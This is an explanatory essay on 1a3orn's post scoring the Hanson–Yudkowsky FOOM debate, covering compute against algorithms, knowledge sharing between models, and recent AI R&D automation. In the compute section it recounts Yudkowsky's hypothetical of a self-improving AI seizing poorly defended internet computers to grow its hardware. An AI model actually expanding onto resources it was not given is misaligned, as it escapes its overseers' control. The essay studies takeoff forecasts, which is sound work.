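# "Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?" by 1a3orn

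## The debate and how the post scores it

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, published on the forum LessWrong in June 2023. It revisits a debate, begun in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. 1a3orn compares seven predictions from the debate with about fifteen years of AI progress and concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better". 1a3orn can see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how one weighs the topics.

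### The debate

Hanson, of George Mason University, had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At the time, the institute hoped to build its own self-improving AI, and in 2006 it asked on its website for money to do so.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in a long series of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. In June 2011 they debated in person for about ninety minutes at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or the first industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience backed the motion and 40 opposed it;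 afterwards, 32 backed it and 33 opposed it, with many more undecided. Hanson called this a "win" and added that contrarians usually win such debates. In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, together with a long technical report by Yudkowsky. This book is the only text that 1a3orn scores.

"FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in one AI's abilities, over weeks or hours, that leaves it far ahead of everything else. Such an AI would produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades. (He was less strict about the speed elsewhere: near the end of the 2008 exchange he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would still carry his argument.)

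FOOM is driven by recursive self-improvement. Suppose programmers give a capable AI an ordinary programming job, such as writing a better algorithm for storing memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself, and the improved AI then takes on the next job. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference in how many further neutrons each neutron releases determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its size after ten thousand rounds. With an average of 1.0006, it grows about four-hundredfold over the same number of rounds.

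Unlike most critics of this scenario, who doubted that it would be fast, Hanson doubted that it would be local. In 2008 he gave a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Yudkowsky described Hanson as expecting an economy of many specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and grow together with their owners, suppliers and customers, something like today's growth with a much shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw man, but his description fits what Hanson said at Jane Street, where he granted that world growth could become very quick and asked only "how local will it be?"

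Hanson's favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and impressed the profession with a demonstration in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. His team had the right technology and a long head start, but it never came close to displacing anybody. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought a mind was different because its design depends on a handful of deep insights that one team might find.

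Much of the debate therefore depended on more modest questions, on which evidence can arrive long before any superintelligence does. If AI systems can easily pass on what they have learned, or if an improvement in one project soon helps the others, growth spreads across projects. If a better AI needs vastly more hardware, a machine in a basement cannot pull far ahead overnight.

### Earlier attempts to keep score

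By 2023, some supporters on each side thought events had settled the debate in their favor. Yudkowsky himself wrote in late 2021 that he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate", and said that Go-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind had surprised Hanson's side.

Jotto999 (2022) objected to such remarks in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complaining that Yudkowsky was claiming credit for a record he had never built. In the comments there, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on how far AI would get and on whether progress would come from general methods or from engineering one domain at a time. Hanson had asked experts how far their fields had come towards human level and used their answers to estimate a wait of some 300 years, a method Christiano called "crazy". But the debate had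 been about a small group taking over the world, and Christiano found that less plausible than it had looked in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions. He did not think Yudkowsky had an unambiguous upper hand.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, went further the same year and criticised Yudkowsky's record over his whole career. Garfinkel wrote that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage, that the older beliefs had turned out wrong, and that the ones still unresolved looked overconfident. He was milder about the 2008 debate. He thought Hanson was closer to right about the importance of computing power and data, but would not defend Hanson's performance as a whole. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples. One critic replied that people who break new ground end up with mixed records, and that most people who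 avoid this kind of criticism have never made a big claim.

### The scoring method

Most of 1a3orn's method guards against cherry-picking. The post gives page numbers and takes its predictions from one document, the 2013 book, so that nobody can search two decades of posts for an embarrassing line. 1a3orn keeps only the predictions on which strong evidence had arrived by 2023, and mostly those that the debaters affirmed more than once. 1a3orn words each prediction so that Yudkowsky affirms it and Hanson denies it.

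1a3orn counts a prediction as better if someone who believed it would have been less surprised by what happened, so neither man has to have been exactly right. The post introduces this test with Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to build AI from a huge hand-written database of facts and rules. Someone who shared Hanson's hopes for Cyc in 2008 would have been far more surprised by the following years than someone who shared Yudkowsky's contempt for it, even though Cyc still has customers and a determined defender could say that it may yet succeed.

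Finally, 1a3orn sorts the claims into five that seem easy to judge and two that depend on how generously one reads the text. In the table, a whole-brain emulation, or "em", is a scanned human brain run as software. Cognitive content is what a system has learned, architecture is its basic design, and compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it.

| Claim, as Yudkowsky would affirm it | Group | 1a3orn's verdict |
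|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Easier | Yudkowsky |
| AI comes before ems | Easier | Yudkowsky, as a small update |
| AIs will not easily exchange cognitive content | Easier | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will rarely help another | Easier | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Easier | Hanson |
| Human content matters little beside the right architecture | Harder | No call |
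| Simple architectures generalise very well | Harder | No call; Yudkowsky probably did not make the claim |

Nothing had tested FOOM itself by 2023, so the post's method could not score it and the table omits it. In 2021 Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". Such a theory implies little about the years before the end, so a score for those years is a better measure of the assumptions around the theory than of the theory itself.

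### A worked example

The surprise test can be stated exactly as a likelihood ratio. For each outcome, this is the probability that a believer in Hanson's view would have given it beforehand, divided by the probability that a believer in Yudkowsky's view would have given it. A ratio above 1 favours Hanson, and a ratio below 1 favours Yudkowsky. If the outcomes are independent given each view, their ratios can be multiplied together. Hanson reasoned this way in 2008, when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his long-run pattern of growth spurts broke off. Hanson gave this a probability of a quarter to a half, hence "one or two bits of surprise" (each bit is a halving of the probability).

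1a3orn attaches no probabilities to the claims. The ones below are invented, and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Outcome | Hanson's view (invented) | Yudkowsky's view (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc leads nowhere much | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| AI runs ahead of ems | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Content passes easily between systems | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Improvements spread between projects | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
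| Progress depends on huge compute | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

The five ratios multiply to about 4.4, so these outcomes favour Hanson's view by a little over four to one, though this result is fragile.

One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* had expected 1a3orn to score the claim about exchanging content in Yudkowsky's favor, arguing that two language models have no good way to learn from each other's internal representations. If the commenter is right and the ratio for that claim changes from 2 to one half, the total drops to 1.1, which is practically a tie.

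1a3orn also says that one of the two sharing claims mirrors the other, and both outcomes follow if the whole field settles on one architecture. Someone who has already seen content pass easily between systems should hardly be surprised that improvements spread too, whichever view they started from. Counting both claims at full strength therefore counts the same evidence twice. With a single sharing claim that favours Hanson by a ratio of 3, the total is 2.2. If that claim favours Yudkowsky by the same margin, the total is 0.25, or four to one in his favour.

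The weight given to Cyc matters just as much. 1a3orn concedes that a reader who weights it heavily "could get them to parity", and in the example a ratio of one in twenty for Cyc produces an exact tie. 1a3orn answers that it would be odd to rate Cyc above compute. I find that reasonable as a judgement about importance, but the test as stated measures surprise, and an unimportant event can be very surprising.

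Hanson's lead in the example also leans on compute. Without that claim, the other four ratios multiply to about 0.9, slightly in Yudkowsky's favour.

### Judging surprise afterwards

A deeper weakness of all these numbers is that somebody has to supply them after the event. Zack Davis made this point in the comments on Jotto999's post, a year before 1a3orn wrote. Davis had a good example against Hanson, who had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Large language models clearly refute that prediction. But Davis warned that asking afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is not the same as having a forecasting record. It is almost as easy to invent reasons why your views fit what happened as to invent reasons for the views in the first place.

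A forecasting record needs probabilities stated in advance on questions a third party can settle. Christiano had tried to get such probabilities from Yudkowsky in 2021 by offering to bet on almost anything, including AI test scores one, two and five years ahead. Yudkowsky doubted they would disagree about the near term, where he expected both of them to extend the same straight trend lines.

A later reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* made Davis's complaint more colourfully, by comparing forecasters with astrologers. In the reviewer's account, forecasters predict the future accurately and write it down, while astrologers are skilled at writing things that people will later read as correct predictions. The reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if serious readers still disagree about how it turned out after its time has passed.

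1a3orn accepts much of this. The sample is small, and 1a3orn skimmed parts of the book that seemed to contain no predictions and may have missed some. On the two harder claims, 1a3orn doubts that either man was clear about what he expected to see. 1a3orn also advises readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. Readers can use the fixed text and page numbers to check whether a debater said something, but not to determine how surprised he should have been by later events.

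The essay later entered LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on which posts have lasted. The voting results for 2023 posts, dated 6 February 2025, link to it. Another reviewer valued revisiting an old debate but thought 1a3orn had misread the evidence at several points. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson seems to have joined the discussion. One commenter, who thought Hanson would reject 1a3orn's reading of him, said they had asked both men on Twitter, but the thread contains no answer from either.

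### Vetted abstractions

A disagreement about method underlay the predictions. Hanson used "abstraction" to mean something that ignores some details to bring out others. For example, working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length and the mass of its head, but not its colour. Anyone can invent an abstraction that fits the past, and people are bad at telling a real pattern from one they have fitted after the fact. Hanson's rule was therefore to rely on vetted abstractions, meaning general rules that have already worked on cases close at hand, when reasoning about something as remote as machine intelligence. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. His own abstractions came mostly from the economics of growth and innovation, where researchers had tested them for decades.

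One of Yudkowsky's replies in Hanson and Yudkowsky was that more than one abstraction usually fits the past. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, could describe progress per year, per dollar of rising investment, or per unit of thinking by human engineers. These descriptions agree as long as humans design the chips, but they lead to different predictions once fast computers do the research, which is the case in dispute.

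Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson applied the rule evenly. Hanson had offered his own paper on economic growth with machine intelligence as an example of the sort of approach he found promising. Yudkowsky objected that the paper made machine workers cheaper over time but left out the possibility that they might think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it stopped being vetted. Hanson answered that economists normally begin with a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers with their speed and training, but he gave no general criterion. When Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have worked for the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas testable beforehand, Hanson allowed that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

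1a3orn sides with Hanson on the rule and endorses it more strongly than any single verdict. Yudkowsky's conclusions about compute, which he drew from human evolution and skull size, were mostly wrong. Hanson used ordinary economics to correctly predict that AI designs would converge and that advances in one system would help its competitors.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than this suggests. Hanson's two successes are the linked claims about sharing, which may count as only one. He also used what he called standard methods to guess that ems would come first. He took the opinions of veteran AI researchers at face value and compared them with a trend projection for brain emulation, and as far as anyone can now tell, he got the order wrong. Yudkowsky sometimes reasoned from the state of the field. When he defended his methods in 2008, he gave examples of ideas that anybody could check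 against the existing field, and one was that AI programs did not share what they had learned. That was true at the time, and it is one of the claims that 1a3orn scores against him.

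## Compute against algorithms

Of the claims 1a3orn scores, the one about compute bears most directly on FOOM. An AI that needs only better algorithms can search for them on the machine it already has without anyone outside noticing, but one that needs a thousand times more hardware has to rent, buy, build or steal it, which usually takes time and leaves traces. The "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described at Jane Street makes sense only if better algorithms are nearly enough on their own.

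### What the two men said

Yudkowsky made this point repeatedly in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion (p. 627). He thought most differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic", although the human brain is about four times bigger (p. 613).

Yudkowsky made his boldest statement when commenting on Hans Moravec's 1988 projection that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. He suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed, and thought one could build a mind about as formidable as a human's on a 2008 desktop, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (p. 257). He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and that the brain must use wasteful methods because neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. He added that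 his estimate had "no real numbers behind it".

Yudkowsky thought more hardware could still help. An AI slowly improving itself on a thousand processors might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a bigger cloud (pp. 261–264). Even if ten thousand times the compute made it only ten times faster, every later improvement would also run on all the new machines, and that might turn a process that was petering out into an explosion. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas he imagined an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes (pp. 265–266).

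That argument works only if the AI starts small. An AI that already fills a large data centre cannot find five thousand more of them to use. Yudkowsky considered a similar case, in which researchers drive the mind's progress, the mind cannot redesign itself, and it either already uses huge amounts of hardware or gains little from more. He thought this unlikely and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree" (pp. 274–275).

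Hanson said less about compute. After the Jane Street debate, he wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497). He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources" (p. 498). 1a3orn quotes the sentence about successes without its first word, "Most", which makes Hanson sound more absolute than he was.

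### AlexNet and the growth of compute

1a3orn's case for Hanson starts with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Its main components were all older, but its makers wrote code for graphics chips (GPUs), which let them train a much bigger network than would otherwise have been practical, in about a week. 1a3orn calls this almost exactly what Hanson meant by running old methods more vigorously. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months, and 1a3orn argues that someone who believed Yudkowsky would have found this extremely surprising.

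One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that algorithms had improved performance more than cheaper compute had. The reply was that algorithmic gains had outpaced the fall in the price of compute, but not the growth in the amount people used. OpenAI had estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over roughly these years. The table compares this figure with the others, assuming that the price of an operation halved every eighteen months to two years, in line with Moore's law.

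| Quantity, 2012–2020 | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | about 65,000 | 16 |
| Operations per dollar | 16 to 40 | 4 to 5.3 |
| Spending per run (the first row divided by the second) | 1,600 to 4,100 | 10.7 to 12 |
| Algorithmic efficiency on the AlexNet benchmark | 44 | 5.5 |

Algorithmic gains were slightly larger than the fall in the price of an operation, but much smaller than the growth in the number of operations per run, because developers also spent thousands of times more on each run. If the gains from compute and algorithms multiply, compute supplied 16 of about 21.5 doublings, or about three-quarters.

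These figures support Hanson's conclusion better than they support his mechanism. He wrote about falling hardware costs, which explain only four or five of the sixteen doublings. Most of the rest came from people deciding to pay for bigger runs.

The 44-fold figure is also disputed. One commenter thought it ridiculous to treat a gain on one benchmark, counted in arithmetic operations, as a general improvement in algorithms. Another cited estimates for computer vision in which the compute needed for a given result fell by 0.1 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, while the compute in use grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Over eight years, that range runs from a sixfold gain to a hundred-million-fold one, which is too wide to show whether algorithms or compute mattered more. The commenter who had first put algorithms well ahead conceded that they had remembered the upper bound. I think the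 fairest point against Yudkowsky came from a later commenter, who said that even the estimates most favorable to him give algorithms and compute about equal weight, while he had expected algorithms to dominate.

### Ideas, researchers and chips

Some readers thought 1a3orn had the causes backwards. One imagined sending researchers in 2008 either modern GPUs or *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This reader thought that researchers with the GPUs might eventually have invented the transformer, but that researchers with the paper would have got far quickly on the hardware they had or could buy.

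1a3orn admitted they would probably prefer the paper, but asked what important system had ever worked without a lot of compute. The commenter answered that if people in 2008 had been given the recipe for a small working GPT model, perhaps the six-billion-weight GPT-J, they could have built one within a year using existing GPUs or custom chips.

A rich company could have obtained enough compute for this in 2008, but a project in a basement could not. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and GPT-J saw about 400 billion tokens, so it needed about 1.4 × 10²² operations. If a graphics card of 2008 could sustain 200 billion operations a second, about 2,300 cards would finish in a year, though connecting them and fitting the model into their small memories would have been hard. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that algorithms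 are important, but not the claim that little compute is needed.

The same commenter argued that the real bottleneck had been researchers' time. Thinking of experiments, writing the code and analysing the results took longer than waiting for training runs to finish. Even with modern computers in 2008, researchers would have needed many years to reach GPT-3. The commenter added that if Hanson were right, whoever could spend the most on GPUs would have the best models, but any technology company with the right experts could usually find enough money to come close.

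Researchers' time and compute are hard to separate. Another commenter pointed out that experiments are a big part of how software improves, and cheaper compute allows more of them. If someone finds an algorithm by trying a thousand variants on a cluster, it counts as algorithmic progress in the statistics, even though they might not have found it without the cluster. The commenter who defended researcher time also conceded that it "isn't exactly the same thing as algorithmic innovation". Progress through years of trial and error by many people doesn't much resemble one AI having insights overnight.

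### Could a 2008 desktop do it?

A commenter also objected that a trained language model can run on a laptop even if training it takes a data centre. Thinking would then take little compute, as Yudkowsky had supposed, and only finding the right program would take a lot. But the commenter did not believe a 2008 desktop could run a language model.

A rough calculation suggests that it barely could. A good desktop in 2008 might have had 4 gigabytes of memory, read from it at 6 gigabytes a second, and performed 40 billion operations a second. A small current model might have four billion weights, which developers can compress to half a byte each. To produce one token, the computer has to read every weight and do about two operations with it. The training figures in the table are based on a trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards.

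| | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory needed | about 2 gigabytes | about 64 gigabytes |
| Operations needed | 8 billion per token | 2.4 × 10²² in all |
| Time on the 2008 desktop | about a third of a second per token | about 19,000 years |

The old desktop would therefore write about two words a second and take more than three minutes to read a thousand-token prompt. A model that reasons at length before answering might need hours. A 1996 desktop with 32 megabytes of memory could hold about 64 million such weights, a sixtieth of the model.

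The computers of 2008 could have run a program that writes fluent prose, so I think Yudkowsky deserves some credit. But a four-billion-weight model is far from a human-level mind. A commenter in the thread made the same complaint about the models of 2023, that the ones that fitted on a laptop were much worse than the big ones and could not learn in any lasting way. Yudkowsky's estimate was about a mind as capable as a human's, which presumably has to learn.

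The gap between the compute needed to train an AI and the compute needed to run it also matters for FOOM. If improving an AI means training a new version, that still takes a data centre, even if running the AI takes little compute. But low running requirements let the owner of a trained model run many copies of it.

Another commenter objected that we can't infer from the size of today's language models whether a better-designed mind could fit on a home computer. That is right, and it makes the desktop estimate very hard to refute. Yudkowsky later told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that researchers used so much compute because of their own "cognitive limitations", and that nothing basic in computer science required it. 1a3orn replied that what researchers went on to do would still have surprised someone who held Yudkowsky's view. 1a3orn has the stronger argument on the surprise test, which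 concerns expectations rather than physical possibility.

### Small teams and large projects

If AI progress needs vast compute, it also needs a lot of money, so a small group is less likely to surprise the world. Christiano made this point against Yudkowsky in May 2022, in the comments on Jotto999's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He said that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3. He guessed that nine of the 30 could have worked 80% as fast as the whole group, and that he and eight other smart people could build a cutting-edge system in one to two years. Training such a system cost around ten million dollars at the time.

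Christiano estimated that the teams behind the two models were even smaller, with fewer than ten people each, depending on how one counts shared infrastructure. But neither model was close to taking over the world, and later projects were already bigger. No laboratory had pulled far ahead through a cleverer method, and most of the variation between them came from how much each was willing to bet.

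Habryka then suggested that a team with exclusive use of a better coding AI might outperform others three- to fivefold and use the gain to improve its own tools. Christiano thought this sounded more like the world Hanson predicted, especially since companies were selling such tools to everybody.

Ten months later Zack Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors, including some people in product management and legal work. Habryka agreed that this was "definitely counterevidence" and said he had moved away from his view over the previous year, though he still expected many small groups to stay within twelve months of the frontier. On this point the evidence favours Hanson, because although a small team can have the crucial idea, it has needed a large organisation's computers to get the full benefit.

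### What has changed since 2023

More recent work is kinder to Yudkowsky on algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F the compute used to train it, k the gain from extra compute, and b the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

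The image benchmark's 44-fold gain over eight years works out to only 1.6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better algorithms account for slightly more than half of that rise and compute for the rest. Their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because k differed among the three model families.

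Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has much better data on its own training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically guessed too high. Christiano's 2022 prediction that improvements from cleverness would continue to shrink now looks wrong, at least if cleverness includes the ordinary engineering of better training methods.

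None of this makes Yudkowsky's basement scenario plausible. The 2008 desktop would need about eighty million years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Yudkowsky looks increasingly right that better algorithms can drive fast progress, but he still seems just as wrong about how little hardware they need.

Compute and algorithms could also be less separate than the equation implies. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and said they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run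 of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer who did only small runs would hardly notice the technique, while one who scaled up would record a large algorithmic gain that came partly from having more compute.

If much of the recent progress is like this, an AI with fixed hardware would probably make slower gains than the historical figures suggest. Davidson agrees that this counts against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that the scale of their runs changes too little in that time to inflate the result much. He wants the companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

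There are signs that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 pretrained OpenAI models, before any further training, predicted text from the company's codebase. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This curve alone does not show how much of the speedup came from algorithms and how much from compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, of the AI evaluation group METR, as saying that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

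Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM to begin when an AI became able to do AI theory itself (p. 268). AI systems now do a good deal of AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking their share of this work, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports the company's figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks that Claude models investigated and rated. It measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress.

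This is closer to the loop Yudkowsky described than anything that existed when 1a3orn wrote. A company that already owns a data centre could run such a loop for some time without buying more hardware. But it is happening over months, inside a large company that monitors its AI agents and blocks about one in 47,000 of their actions. Hanson's doubts about a sudden, unnoticed takeoff on a cheap machine have held up better than his view that new methods deserve only a little credit.

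## Whether AI systems can share what they learn

A company whose AI finds better methods pulls away from its rivals only if they can't get those methods too. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2013 with countries and species. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge from other countries. Our ancestors kept getting further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool (pp. 658–659). If AI projects can copy each other as countries do, a leader's gains soon help its rivals and growth is global. Growth stays local if the gains accumulate within one project, as genetic improvements do within a species.

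1a3orn judges two claims on this subject in Hanson's favor, one about AI systems exchanging cognitive content and one about improvements spreading between projects. The second can be true without the first, because two companies can use the same published algorithm and still have no way to combine what their models know.

### What the two men expected

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, one of the 2008 posts in the book, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could buy a standard database of cognitive content and plug it into a new AI. Databases of chess games existed, but each program had to draw its own lessons from them. He blamed the variety of AI architectures, and found it very hard to imagine any two of the designs presented at conferences sharing what they had learned.

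Yudkowsky expected even AIs with the same design to have trouble sharing what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language" (p. 278). They could agree on a common term by looking at one apple together, but they would need a whole language of such terms. He thought that as AIs became more sophisticated, sharing would get harder before it got easier. He allowed that closely related AIs deliberately designed to trade content might be an exception (p. 279).

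He thought similar barriers would stop improvements from spreading, since an AI can change its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. 1a3orn's quotation leaves out his qualification that a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform might be well worth selling, although only a few algorithms had ever come into general use (pp. 280–281).

Hanson replied that the variety was temporary. Almost every new technology starts out in many styles, he argued, as cars did when some ran on steam. Then people build versions and learn what works, the popular approach attracts more users, and competitors end up varying the details (p. 339). He thought conference visionaries were a poor guide to commercial software, whose makers try much harder to match standards.

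Hanson was right about convergence. By 2023 most of the field had settled on neural networks, and to a great degree on the transformer. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that neural networks had spread for commercial reasons and not because they were better, but Hanson's argument had relied on commercial pressure. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat toward Hanson's view. He wrote that Hanson's argument and the fast progress of open-source chess programs had made a shared takeoff "not completely unthinkable" to him (p. 664). 1a3orn dates this concession to the 2011 debate, but it comes from the later technical report.

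### Three ways to pass on what a network knows

1a3orn argues that once the designs converged, sharing content turned out to be fairly easy. Developers routinely build new programs using the encodings of an existing network, which are the lists of numbers it computes internally for a text or an image. They did this with BERT, a Google language model, and with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They could also average the weights of two related image generators and get a sensible mixture. 1a3orn concludes that the thoughts of different networks are "not remotely" in different languages.

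The commenter who would have scored this claim for Yudkowsky thought that averaging worked only for image generators. As far as they knew, developers nearly always trained a new large language model from scratch after changing the architecture. A second commenter agreed, and said that the amount developers throw away would surprise even a casual observer.

A commenter called cfoster0 replied with a list of papers covering three techniques, each with different requirements for the two networks.

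Weight averaging is the simplest. A developer takes two networks of the same shape, adds each weight in one to the matching weight in the other, and divides by two. Wortsman and colleagues, in *Model soups* (2022), fine-tuned one image model several times with different settings and found that an average of the results could beat the best single version. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data.) In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which leaves a list of changes for each task. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ and θ₂ for two fine-tuned versions, then

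θ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ(θ₂ − θ₀)

adds both sets of changes to one model, with λ setting their strength. When λ is one half, this is the plain average.

Averaging can fail badly if the networks started from different weights. For example, two tiny networks might each have one input, x, and two units in the middle. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each network then adds its two units' outputs.

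| Network | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B both compute the absolute value of x, but their two units are in opposite order, so averaging their weights produces a network that outputs zero for every input. Swapping B's units first would make the two networks identical, and averaging them would then do no harm. A layer with ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

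The tutorial *Model Merging*, by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes algorithms that search for a matching order of units. It also points out that the search is harder for transformers, which can represent the same function in many more ways than by reordering units. It is easier to let the networks share the early part of their training. In one experiment, researchers trained a single network, copied it, and trained the copies separately. After enough shared training, the copies stayed close enough to be averaged.

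The sceptical commenter thought the need for a shared start was "a pretty huge obstacle" and would rule out most pairs of large language models. cfoster0 accepted this for averaging, but not for the other two techniques.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer records the teacher's answers to many prompts, then adjusts the student's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. If the developer can also see the probability p that the teacher gave to each possible token, the student can learn to minimise −Σ p log q, where q is its own probability for that token. It then also learns how much probability the teacher gave to the alternatives. The two models can have completely different designs, and the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. But distillation still requires training the student, which takes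 many answers and a good deal of compute. cfoster0 noted that hobbyists were already using text from GPT-4 to train variants of LLaMA, Meta's language model.

Stitching joins two existing models with a small trained connector. Suppose a vision model turns a photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers, while a language model represents each token as a list of 4,096. The connector can be a grid of 1,024 × 4,096 weights, about 4.2 million, that converts the shorter list into the longer one. The developer feeds a photograph through the vision model and the connector into the language model, then compares the output with a human-written caption. Training changes only the connector, which has less than a tenth of a percent as many weights as a language model with seven billion. The developer needs access to the internals of both models and paired examples, such as photographs with captions.

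The paper that cfoster0 cited for stitching, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues' *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), differs slightly because it kept a language model fixed and trained a vision network to suit it. Another commenter cited later work in which a simple linear connector was enough to join two fixed models. One sceptic in the thread had asked how anybody could share content between GPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the first versions of Stable Diffusion processed prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI had trained for another system and then published.

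### What has worked since 2023

The commenters also disagreed about the future. One expected that after two or three years of progress in moving knowledge between language models, people would be able to train one model on code and another on ordinary text, then join them. This commenter thought people had made little effort to do so because most models had been trained on nearly the same text and had little knowledge to transfer. Another suggested making a translator by joining an English-only model to a Japanese-only one, using less than 1% of the compute that had gone into training them. A sceptic expected that training a translator from scratch with the same small amount of compute would produce a better one.

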